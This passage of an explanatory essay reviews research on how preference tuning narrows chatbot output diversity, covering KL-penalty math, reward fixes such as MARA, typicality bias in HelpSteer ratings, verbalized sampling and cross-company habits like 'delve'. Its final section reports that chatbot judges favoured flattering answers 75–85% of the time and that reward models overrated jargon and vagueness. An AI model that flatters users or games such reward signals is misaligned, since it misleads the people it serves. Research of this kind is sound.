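In the exchange with Janus, Christiano pointed out that the reward model scores each answer without any information about the language model's other answers, so the thousandth copy of the scarecrow joke gets the same reward as the first.

People's preferences do depend on the other answers. Someone who asks for five story ideas in order to choose one wants five different ideas. Christiano thought that RLHF could still teach a model to randomise sensibly with enough data, but that this might take orders of magnitude more labels. He thought OpenAI should be interested in fixing the problem, and that its priority should depend on how often customers cared about it.

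The average reward, Σ π(y) R(y), has no term that rewards variety. If one goldfish poem scores 1.00 and fifty others score 0.99, a model that always writes the first averages 1.00, and a model that writes all fifty-one averages slightly less.

The KL penalty does favor variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states that the negative of the KL divergence equals the model's entropy plus the average log-probability of its answers under the reference model. The complete objective therefore includes an entropy bonus with weight β. Repetition increases the penalty, even though it doesn't lower the reward.

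Going from rhyming half the poems to rhyming all of them raises the average reward by half of 0.405, or about 0.20. It also adds β ln 2, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1, to the penalty, so the gain is almost three times the added penalty.

Collapsing onto one exact text incurs a much larger penalty. If the reference model gives a particular goldfish poem a probability of e^(−60), or about 1 in 10^26, then writing only that poem adds 60β to the penalty. At β = 0.1 this is 6, so the poem would have to score 6 above the average to make up for it. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this means raters would have to prefer it to an average poem by about 400 to 1. At β = 0.001 the poem would have to score only 0.06 above the average, which means raters would prefer it less than 52% of the time.

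With a moderate penalty, the objective favours producing poems of one kind much more than repeating a single poem. The 1-or-2 task is an extreme case because the reference model already gives both answers often, so always giving the same one adds almost nothing to the penalty.

### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues used the formula to design a reward whose best solution is varied. They call the method mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. It needs a threshold for what counts as a good answer. In each batch, the program finds the good answer z that the reference model considers most likely. It then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

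R(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. The added term is larger for answers that are less likely under the reference model, and it exactly cancels their disadvantage. With this reward in the formula for the best solution, π_ref(y) drops out and every good answer gets the same probability.

The adjustment can be very small. If the reference model outputs 1 twice as often as 2 and β is 0.01, the extra reward for 2 is 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007. In many of the runs on the 1-or-2 task with this adjustment, the model still learned the format and also learned to give the two numbers almost equally often. The method doesn't need a separate measure of how different two answers are.

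That convenience is also a limitation, because two poems that differ by one word count as two answers, and making them equally likely adds no variety that a reader would care about. In the researchers' drug design experiment, for example, MARA found slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method in each main comparison, though the difference was usually small enough to be explained by variation between runs. On measures of how much the molecules differed in structure, it did about as well as the standard method.

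Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs in the batch. If a batch of sixteen contains twelve 1s and four 2s, each 1 gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each 2 gets 1/0.25, or 4. The rarer answer's advantage shrinks as it becomes more common, and training can settle when each answer's share of the batch is proportional to its original reward.

They tested this on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. Ordinary training with an exploration bonus put most of its probability on one region, as did FlowRL, an earlier method. The new method covered all four, and its results were about a tenth as far from the ideal distribution as those of the other two. On a four-dimensional grid with sixteen such regions, the new method reduced this distance by less than a third. Applying it to poems would be harder because no two long answers are identical,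 so a developer would first have to decide which poems count as the same.

Two other proposals change the penalty. Slocum and colleagues separate its two parts, so that a developer can raise the bonus for variety without tying the model more closely to the reference. When they asked a DPO model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, it kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Raising the temperature to 1.4 varied the stories but filled some with nonsense. Their method added variety with much less damage. It also helped with hard maths problems when the model had many attempts, but ordinary DPO remained better on easy and medium ones.

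Xiao and colleagues first tried removing the reference model from the penalty, leaving only the bonus for variety. In theory this makes the model match the raters exactly, but one of their two models began to write unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) of more than 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and a reward model trained on real answers may score them very inaccurately. The reference model brings its own biases into the result, but it also keeps the text readable. The researchers got readable text by applying the pure variety bonus only where the reference model gave a reasonably high probability. This version matched the reward model's preferences better than ordinary RLHF did, by 29% for one model and 41% for the other on their measure.

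### Little change on ordinary chat requests

The same paper by GX-Chen and colleagues contains evidence that a few hundred steps of ordinary training need not ruin a chatbot's variety, even though the 1-or-2 task suggests they would. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from real chatbot conversations, and a reward model scored the answers. They then drew ten answers to each prompt in a separate set, chosen because its prompts allow many different acceptable answers.

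The table compares two standard methods, GRPO and RLOO, with two versions of MARA, one for each form of the KL penalty. "Distinct answers" estimates how many different ideas the ten answers contain. The last column comes from a second reward model that was not used in training.

| Model | Distinct answers | Variety of wording | Distance in meaning | Separate reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
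| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, other penalty | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

Ordinary training hardly changed the number of distinct answers. The drops of 0.05 and 0.13 are well within the margin of error of about 0.25 for each figure. But the meanings moved about 12% closer together, which the count of distinct answers doesn't show, even as the wording became more varied. The Olmo 3 stories had the same combination, but to a much greater degree.

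The average score from the reward model used in training rose from 10.9 to about 15, so the training did have an effect. But it probably stopped far short of the objective's best solution, which would be extremely concentrated given a small β and score differences of several points. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to stop its training early too. They object that stopping early only reduces the bias, because training still moves the model toward the wrong solution. For a user, though, how much the model has changed matters more than the solution it would eventually reach.

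The starting point may also explain part of the result. The model had presumably already been through post-training, since the researchers had to switch off its reasoning mode for the test. It started with four distinct ideas in ten answers, so it had less diversity to lose than a true base model would. In the Think line of Olmo 3, too, the later stages reduced diversity only a little because SFT had already reduced it so much.

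The length of the answers probably matters too. The 1-or-2 task has only two good answers, and the model gave each often enough for the feedback loop to act on it. A chat request has a huge number of possible answers, and a model rarely writes the same one twice. The loop can still strengthen a *kind* of answer, but only if the model learns to treat many different texts as similar. The drop in distance between meanings could be an early sign of this, although removing irrelevant answers might also cause a drop of that size.

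MARA's results here are encouraging but not decisive. The better version reached 4.62 distinct answers against RLOO's 3.88, a gap about twice the combined margin of error. The other version reached 4.14, which could be chance. Neither version increased the distance in meaning. Both scored higher on the separate reward model, so the extra ideas do not seem to have made the answers worse, but no people read them.

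## Whether raters favour familiar text: the HelpSteer ratings

With a weak KL penalty, preference tuning can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that only a slight majority of raters prefer. This would help explain bland and repetitive answers if raters in general leaned slightly towards the same kind of text. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025, later at ICML 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters tend to choose the more familiar and predictable of two equally good answers, which they call typicality bias.

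The idea that raters favour familiar text comes from psychology. People like something more simply because they have met it before, which is called the mere-exposure effect. Research on processing fluency found that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to read. People also look less critically at things that fit their expectations. None of this research concerned chatbots, so it makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't show that raters behave this way.

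If raters favour familiar text, a conventional goldfish poem would beat an odd one slightly more often than it should, and the same would happen with stories, jokes and advice. This would happen even if no rater especially liked rhyme or the scarecrow joke.

### The test

Zhang and colleagues used two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to measure how familiar each answer was. A base model gives high probabilities to wording that resembles much of what people have written. For each model, they averaged the log probabilities it gave to the tokens in an answer.

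The ratings came from HelpSteer, a public dataset from Nvidia in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They then assumed that the reward for an answer y has two parts (leaving out a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt):

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

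Here R_true is the score the answer would get on merit alone, π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, familiarity makes no difference. They estimated α by using the difference in familiarity to predict which answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness score. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

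The effect is moderate. According to the appendix of *Verbalized Sampling*, a one-standard-deviation difference in familiarity multiplied the odds that raters preferred the more familiar answer by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM. At odds of 1.42 to 1, raters prefer the more familiar answer about 59% of the time. The Decoder's article *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses* therefore overstates the finding when it reports that raters "almost always" picked the answers that were most likely under the base models.

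Zhang and colleagues also used all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness, and adjusted statistically for the difference in correctness. The estimates of α fell only slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

They then checked four preference datasets with five smaller base models, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. They counted how often the base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer. The rate was between 56% and 62% on three of the datasets. On the fourth, which contains human comparisons of summaries, it was between 52% and 56%, and the lowest figure is within sampling error of the 50% expected by chance.

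These checks are weaker than the main test because they don't compare answers that are equally correct. A correct, relevant answer is probably both easier to predict and more popular, so predictability and ratings should agree somewhat even without any bias. In UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, GPT-4 supplied the labels instead of people, so its results can't directly show a human bias.

### Other explanations for the ratings

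Two answers with the same correctness score can still differ in organisation, relevance or clarity, and a base model will often assign the better one a higher probability. Clumsy grammar, abrupt changes of subject and garbled sentences all lower an answer's probability, and raters have good reason to mark them down. If enough answers in HelpSteer have these faults, α could be positive even if raters had no preference between a conventional answer and an original one when both were well written.

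Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which the most and least predictable generated text was lower in quality. A single α can't represent that pattern, because it makes ratings always rise with familiarity. Estimating α again using only fluent, relevant answers would help, because differences in probability among them are more likely to reflect originality.

Length is another possible explanation. Later words in an answer are usually easier to predict because the model has more context, so a longer answer can have a higher average probability. Raters may also find a longer answer more helpful. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored stories without the prompt, a story consisting only of the word "Silence" appeared far less predictable than normal prose, mainly because it was so short. Zhang and colleagues' formula includes the prompt, which reduces this effect of length, but their analysis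 doesn't adjust for length itself.

The ratings also measure helpfulness rather than literary merit. Someone who asks how to reset a router has good reason to want a conventional answer. The nearest evidence on poems comes from West and Potts, who found that people's overall preference had almost no relation to originality. This suggests that raters don't reward originality in short poems, but it doesn't suggest that they penalise it.

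If preference tuning passes raters' liking for familiar text on to models, the trained models might also favour such text when they act as judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by asking models which of two stories was better, adjusting for length. No trained model favoured the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did, though they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. This is only indirect evidence against typicality bias, because the judges were small language models, not reward models fitted to people's ratings.

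The HelpSteer analysis shows that raters favoured answers to which base models assigned high probability, even after accounting for correctness. It doesn't show how much of this preference was due to familiarity itself.

### From a mild bias to a narrow model

Zhang and colleagues next worked out what preference tuning would do with such a bias. In the objective's best solution, each reference probability is multiplied by e^(R(y)/β). The biased part of the reward contributes e^(α ln π_ref(y)/β), which equals π_ref(y)^(α/β). Combining this with the reference probability already in the formula gives

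π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) e^(R_true(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out. Training then raises each answer's reference probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Without the bias, the exponent would be 1, and equally good answers would keep their original proportions. The bias raises the exponent, which shifts probability towards the more familiar answer. Suppose the reference model gives one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, and the split becomes about 94 to 6.

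That example shows how the formula works, but it can't predict what happens to a real chatbot, because the fitted α and a real β are on different scales. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer estimate uses the average per token. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. At β = 0.1 the exponent is then only 1.03, and the split remains close to 60 to 40.

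The bias could still matter for broad kinds of answer. On HelpSteer, the difference of one standard deviation was worth ln 1.42, or about 0.35, in reward. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of that size multiplies the odds of the higher-reward kind by about 33. If the reference model wrote conventional and unusual stories equally often, and conventional ones earned 0.35 more reward, the optimal model would write conventional stories about 97% of the time. This assumes that the HelpSteer result applies to stories and the developer keeps the rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale.

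Zhang and colleagues also treat the base model as the reference, but developers usually use the model after SFT. The formula then combines the SFT model's probabilities with a preference for text that is likely under the base model, so the result is no longer a simple power of either model's probabilities.

Typicality bias can't be the only cause of lost variety. The model that learned to answer only 1 or only 2 was trained without raters, and Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in stories during SFT. Simple sharpening also keeps the base model's most likely answer on top, but only three of Ansari's 15 tuned models kept their base model's most common number. Zhang and colleagues call the bias one pervasive cause, which is compatible with these results, but they also say that it plays a central role. To support that stronger claim, they would need to show that a model keeps more variety when the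 preference for familiar text is removed from its training ratings, and they didn't run that experiment.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested a way for users to get more variety from an existing model. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. They call this verbalized sampling, because the model writes out a set of possibilities in words. They reason that a narrow model will give the most typical response to any request. If the request is for one joke, that response is a stock joke, but the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes has to contain different ones.

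*Verbalized Sampling* tests the method on continuing poems, continuing stories and writing jokes, with models from several companies. It measures how much thirty answers to each prompt differ in meaning, with 100 as the maximum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the answers' quality. The table gives the paper's averages across models.

| | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity: one answer per request | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
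| Diversity: plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Diversity: five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Quality: one answer per request | 61.9 | 59.3 | 84.0 |
| Quality: plain list of five | 61.2 | 56.9 | 82.8 |
| Quality: five with probabilities | 61.0 | 56.5 | 82.8 |

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. Asking for a list of answers without probabilities achieved most of that gain, from about 60% of it for stories to almost 90% for jokes. Adding the probabilities helped somewhat, especially with poems and stories.

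People also found the texts more varied. Thirty people per task rated how different the two texts in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For poems, the average rose from 1.90 with single requests to 2.07 with lists and 2.39 with verbalized sampling. For jokes, the corresponding averages were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01. They rated only variety, so all the evidence on quality comes from a language model's scores. Those scores changed little on average, but some models scored noticeably lower. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 48.7 to 41.5 for poems and from 84.3 to 76.4 for jokes.

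Diversity increased 1.5 to 2 times as much in the larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as in their smaller versions. Users can also ask for answers with probabilities below a threshold, such as 1%. Lowering the threshold made the answers more varied.

### Whether the variety is hidden or erased

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. This figure comes from one family, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. Its base model scored 22.5 for diversity. After DPO, the score for single answers was 5.3, and verbalized sampling raised it to about 15. A different prompt can do this without retraining, so the model must still be able to produce much of the variety missing from its default answers.

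A model can match the base model's amount of variety without recovering its range. When a model writes five jokes in one reply, it has the earlier ones in context and can avoid repeating them, so it may just be producing differences on request. Some of the base model's 22.5 may also come from irrelevant text that isn't worth recovering.

Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states and compared the results with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. They measured the mismatch as a KL divergence, where zero is a perfect match. For GPT-4.1, the divergence was 0.54 when the model was asked for one state at a time and 0.14 when it was asked to state probabilities. For Claude 4 Sonnet, it fell from 0.76 to 0.15. So these models retain some information about how common each state is, though their answers rarely reflect it when they are asked for one name. Zhang and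 colleagues describe this as a toy task, and poems about goldfish can't be counted on the web in the same way.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar split. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 separate conversations. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%, but those numbers were in the prompt. Their test on opinion surveys is more informative because the model didn't have the answers. They measured error as the share of responses that would have to change to match the real survey. The error was 0.46 when the model simulated people one at a time and 0.22 when they asked it for the whole distribution.

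They also found that asking for a plain list of examples worked as well as asking for a set of probabilities. Both had an average error of 0.03 on five simple tasks, while eight ways of asking for one answer at a time all had errors of at least 0.43. In the OLMo-2 family, the error with single answers had already risen from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, before any preference tuning. Preference tuning with DPO then raised it to 0.41, and RLVR raised it to 0.44.

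Raising the temperature is a poor way to reach alternatives that are still in the model, as Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They stopped a model partway through a reply, tried many possible next tokens, let the model finish each version, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Good continuations appeared far down the model's ranking of next tokens, but they were mixed with bad ones. A higher temperature makes both more likely, and no cutoff can keep all the good ones without also keeping bad ones. Asking for a list avoids this problem because the model can choose a different idea and then write it as fluently as usual.

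The probabilities a model states are less trustworthy than its answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that a request of this kind can reproduce the base model's distribution, but their proof assumes that the model states roughly the right probabilities. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a study of simulated consumers, the probabilities a model stated differed markedly from those implied by its choices. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that stated distributions tend to match human behaviour better than repeated single answers do, except in models trained specifically on behavioural data. Stated probabilities can therefore be useful estimates of what people do, even if they don't accurately describe what the model itself would do.

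### Later comparisons

Other researchers have confirmed that verbalized sampling adds variety, but they often found a larger loss of quality. In *Creative Priming* (2026), it produced more diverse responses than a competing method on all four models tested, but a model judge scored its answers below ordinary ones on both GPT models (85.2 against 89.7 for GPT-5.4, and 83.2 against 90.6 for GPT-5-nano). Combining the two methods gave the best results on every measure that counted both quality and variety. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), verbalized sampling had the highest embedding-based novelty across all three models and four datasets, but usually the lowest quality. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but both found that greater variety tended to come with lower quality.

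Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. Together with Jang and colleagues' results, this suggests that a user who wants a choice of goldfish poems can just ask for several at once.

The method also works outside creative writing. *PopGen* (2026) used it to invent varied partners for training AI systems to cooperate with strangers, and it consistently increased diversity. Generating extra candidates and discarding the weak ones improved quality with little loss of variety. But in the version that asks for further answers over several turns, switching to a stronger model raised quality and slightly reduced diversity, so the finding that stronger models gain more doesn't hold for every version of the method.

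### A mistake by raters or a taste users share

Users can ask for a list whatever causes the sameness, but a developer deciding whether to correct the ratings needs to know whether raters were wrong to favour familiar text. If they were, the correction should improve the answers, but if users share the raters' taste, it could give them answers they like less.

Raters may favour familiar text by mistake when they are rushed. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. Familiar wording is easy to judge quickly, so raters could rely on it instead of assessing the text more carefully. Developers could test this by giving some raters more time and a "cannot judge" option, then estimating α separately for each group. A smaller α among the raters with more time would mean that haste had caused part of the bias.

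But the psychological effects behind the hypothesis apply to people in general, including users. They can still lead anyone to believe a false answer because it is easy to read, but in a joke or a bedtime story, ease of reading may be part of what people enjoy. Readers in the experiment with ChatGPT and famous poets also liked simple verse, which suggests that paid raters aren't the only people with this taste.

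User ratings don't automatically settle the question. The French government runs a public service where people ask questions and compare chatbots' answers. Its description, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that an answer's style can sway these choices and that this influence is hard to separate from genuine preference. A reply's speed may also make it seem more fluent or reliable.

Raters who compare single answers also can't judge how tiresome a good joke becomes when a chatbot keeps repeating it. Developers could instead show people two sets of five jokes, one conventional and one more varied, with equally good jokes in each. If people still chose the conventional set, that would be much better evidence of a shared taste than the HelpSteer ratings.

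## Habits shared by chatbots from different companies

Chatbots from different companies share many habits, including favourite words and stock metaphors. This could be because most people share certain tastes, which training would pass on to chatbots whichever raters a company hires. But the habits could also come from the base models, which companies train on much the same web text, or from other companies' chatbots, whose answers developers may train on directly or raters may paste in, as Schulman suspected.

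Base models help separate these explanations, since a habit that comes straight from web text should appear in them before any post-training. Copying between models can spread even a habit that nobody likes, but it can't explain where the habit began, because some model must have had it first.

### The rise of "delve"

By 2024, many people had noticed that words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" had suddenly become common in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had become more common since 2020 without an obvious reason (which ruled out "omicron", for example). They also had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept only the words that it used significantly more than the human authors had. That left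 21 words, including "delve".

These words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and preprint abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so ChatGPT probably wasn't just repeating the web text it was trained on. Juzek and Ward also checked a popular theory that ChatGPT got "delve" from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word was supposedly more common. They found no regional variety of English that used the 21 words especially often. But they had only about a million words of text for most varieties, which isn't much for studying rare words.

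Meta's chat model seems to share ChatGPT's style. Juzek and Ward measured how surprising the ChatGPT and human abstracts were, word by word, to two versions of Llama 2. The two sets were about equally surprising to the base version (1.63 for ChatGPT's and 1.62 for the human ones), but ChatGPT's were clearly less surprising to the chat version (0.89 against 1.05). Something in Meta's post-training had moved the model towards ChatGPT's style.

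For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model each continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and "underscore" 4 times, while the post-trained model used them 51 and 125 times. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of those more often than the human authors did.

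So post-training produced the habit, but we can't tell from this comparison which step was responsible. Juzek and Ward favour preference tuning, partly because nobody has shown that instruction tuning makes models overuse words. That is a weak reason, given how much SFT changed the Olmo 3 models.

For better evidence, Juzek and Ward designed an experiment that imitated the rating process. The post-trained Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained "delve" or another notorious chatbot word, since participants might recognise those. They scored each of the remaining 8,710 versions by counting the words that post-training had made more common, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring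 one.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people online, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. They asked each person to judge twenty pairs of texts, in which one version had more of the overused words, and to complete five checks on attention and English. After removing almost half of the participants, mostly for failing the attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

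They call this result highly significant, but their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person contributed as many as twenty. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. This model also gave 52.4%, but they tested whether that figure differed from zero when they should have compared it with 50%. The standard error, calculated from their numbers, is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about one and a half standard errors above an even split, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

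If the preference is real, training could still magnify it. A model that used the two styles equally often before training would, if training fully optimized the objective, use the style with more of these words about 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01.

The results for "nuanced" fit less well. The word had the largest increase of any, about 80-fold, yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data. They suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" seems to have done in their inconclusive 2024 experiment. If so, raters may once have liked words that readers now associate with chatbots, and a model trained on the old ratings would keep using them.

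### The same metaphor from many models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of whole answers. They had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations 50 times each, and they report results for 25 of the models in detail. They compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked for an advertisement for iPhone cases.

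These numbers are well above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for answers to unrelated requests. Some of the gap is expected, because any two sensible descriptions of an iPhone case will share a subject and some vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues note that the unrelated answers are only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a better baseline. It takes answers from 43 of the original models and compares pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of pairs from a single model in Jiang and colleagues' data. This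 leaves some extra sameness, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Metaphors for time are one example of this sameness. Jiang and colleagues reported two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the 43 models' 2,150 metaphors, 90% contained a river and only 3% involved weaving. In a new set from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% contained a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, so metaphors for other subjects would probably show less agreement.

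The river is also a very old human metaphor, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody had asked people for metaphors under the same conditions. If most people also chose a river, the models would be reproducing a common human answer. A single user might not mind that, but someone who asks five chatbots for ideas would still get the same metaphor from all five.

### Models compared with people

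*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compares models with people on standard creativity tests. The figures below come from an earlier version, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025). The researchers tested 102 people and 22 models, but their main comparison used seven models, each from a different company, so that closely related models would not distort the result.

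One task was to list unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork. Another was to write a chain of words, each suggested by the last, and a third was to name ten words as unrelated as possible. "Originality" measures how far the answers moved from the prompt or, in the third task, how far the ten words were from one another. "Variety" is the average distance between the answers of different people or different models.

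| Task | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variety: models | Variety: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Scored one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as people's, but they were much more like one another. On the full task, the variety scores were 0.459 for models and 0.738 for people. Part of that gap may come from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the gap shrank by about half, with scores of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Telling the models to be bold and imaginative, and promising $200 for the best score, raised their variety on the full task to 0.576, which was still below the human score.

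In Dolan's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (2026), Wenger says she suspects shared training data is the cause, because companies train most of these models on roughly the same text from the internet. The test can't confirm this, because all the models had been through post-training. Base models trained on the same text might give much more varied answers, as Olmo 3's base model did.

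In a smaller comparison in the 2025 version, five of Meta's Llama models had an average variety of 0.441, and the seven models from different companies had 0.445 on the same objects. The difference was not statistically significant. Dolan reports that models from the same company were more alike, but these averages differ very little. The similarity seems to come from something the companies have in common.

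Wenger also worked on *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), which studied how the sameness has changed by testing 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. It compared only models from different developers that came out at around the same time. On the unusual-uses task, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 for the earliest group to below 0.40 for the latest. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

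To check that no large family of models was driving the trend, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time choosing one model per developer in each period. The distance fell every time, which makes the direction fairly secure for these models. But the runs all reuse the same answers, so they can't rule out a change in something other than ideas, such as length. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into a single embedding, and Wenger and Kenett had found that a prompt that produced longer uses also made the models look more alike. If newer models write longer lists, that could explain some of the decline.

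The decline could come from companies increasingly training their models on other models' answers, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out. It could also come from companies adopting the same training methods or tuning their models for the same tastes.

### How much copying there is

Some open models, including Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, are publicly documented to have copied other chatbots. Models can also develop similar habits when their developers use the same preference data. Many leading open reward models were trained on one public collection of preferences, assembled by the Chinese company Skywork. Two developers who use it will reward similar answers even if neither copies the other's chatbot.

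There is much less evidence about whether raters use chatbots. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect people's answers to three of the requests as a baseline, but abandoned the attempt because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 participants as suspected bots, and the rest gave answers roughly as varied as those in data from before chatbots were common. Both studies asked volunteers on crowdsourcing sites to write answers, and neither studied the raters employed by OpenAI or its rivals. A rater who only has to choose between two answers has less to gain from a chatbot, but could still ask one which answer is better.

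The pattern of similarities between models is also ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models, and the Qwen models that Alibaba offers through its own service, tended to resemble models from outside their families. We would expect this if other companies had copied GPT's answers, but a model that always gave the most typical answer would also resemble other companies' models without any copying. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from machine-written text as possible causes and leave the question open.

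Shared arbitrary habits would be better evidence of copying, because neither taste nor good sense would explain them. One such habit is the number a model picks when asked for a random one. In Ansari's test, Google's gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 settled on different numbers. This is evidence against wholesale copying between those two models, but essays or stories could still have been copied.

### Reward models against fresh human choices

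People can say whether they want a habit, however chatbots acquired it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork collection, across five habits: extra length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

For each habit, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one, exaggerating the habit and leaving the rest alone. Rewriting can change an answer by accident, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the result again to remove the habit, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For every habit except vagueness, which they tested separately, the judges were people in the United States and Britain who had qualified for AI rating work, and the judges had to explain each choice in writing.

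Across the five habits, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the rate varied widely by habit. For lists, it was only about 15%. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. This supports Schulman's belief that people like bullet points, at least when they see a single answer.

By contrast, the reward models favoured jargon and vagueness far more often than people did, and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. If a chatbot trained on these scores fills its answers with technical terms, it isn't giving these readers what they want.

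The results for flattery are harder to interpret. People chose the flattering answer about half the time and the reward models chose it at a similar rate, yet the two disagreed on about 40% of pairs. Random choices would disagree on half the pairs, so this may mostly reflect the lack of any clear preference. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, these chatbots chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who lets such a judge label the training pairs could therefore teach a new model to flatter users even if no person had preferred flattery.

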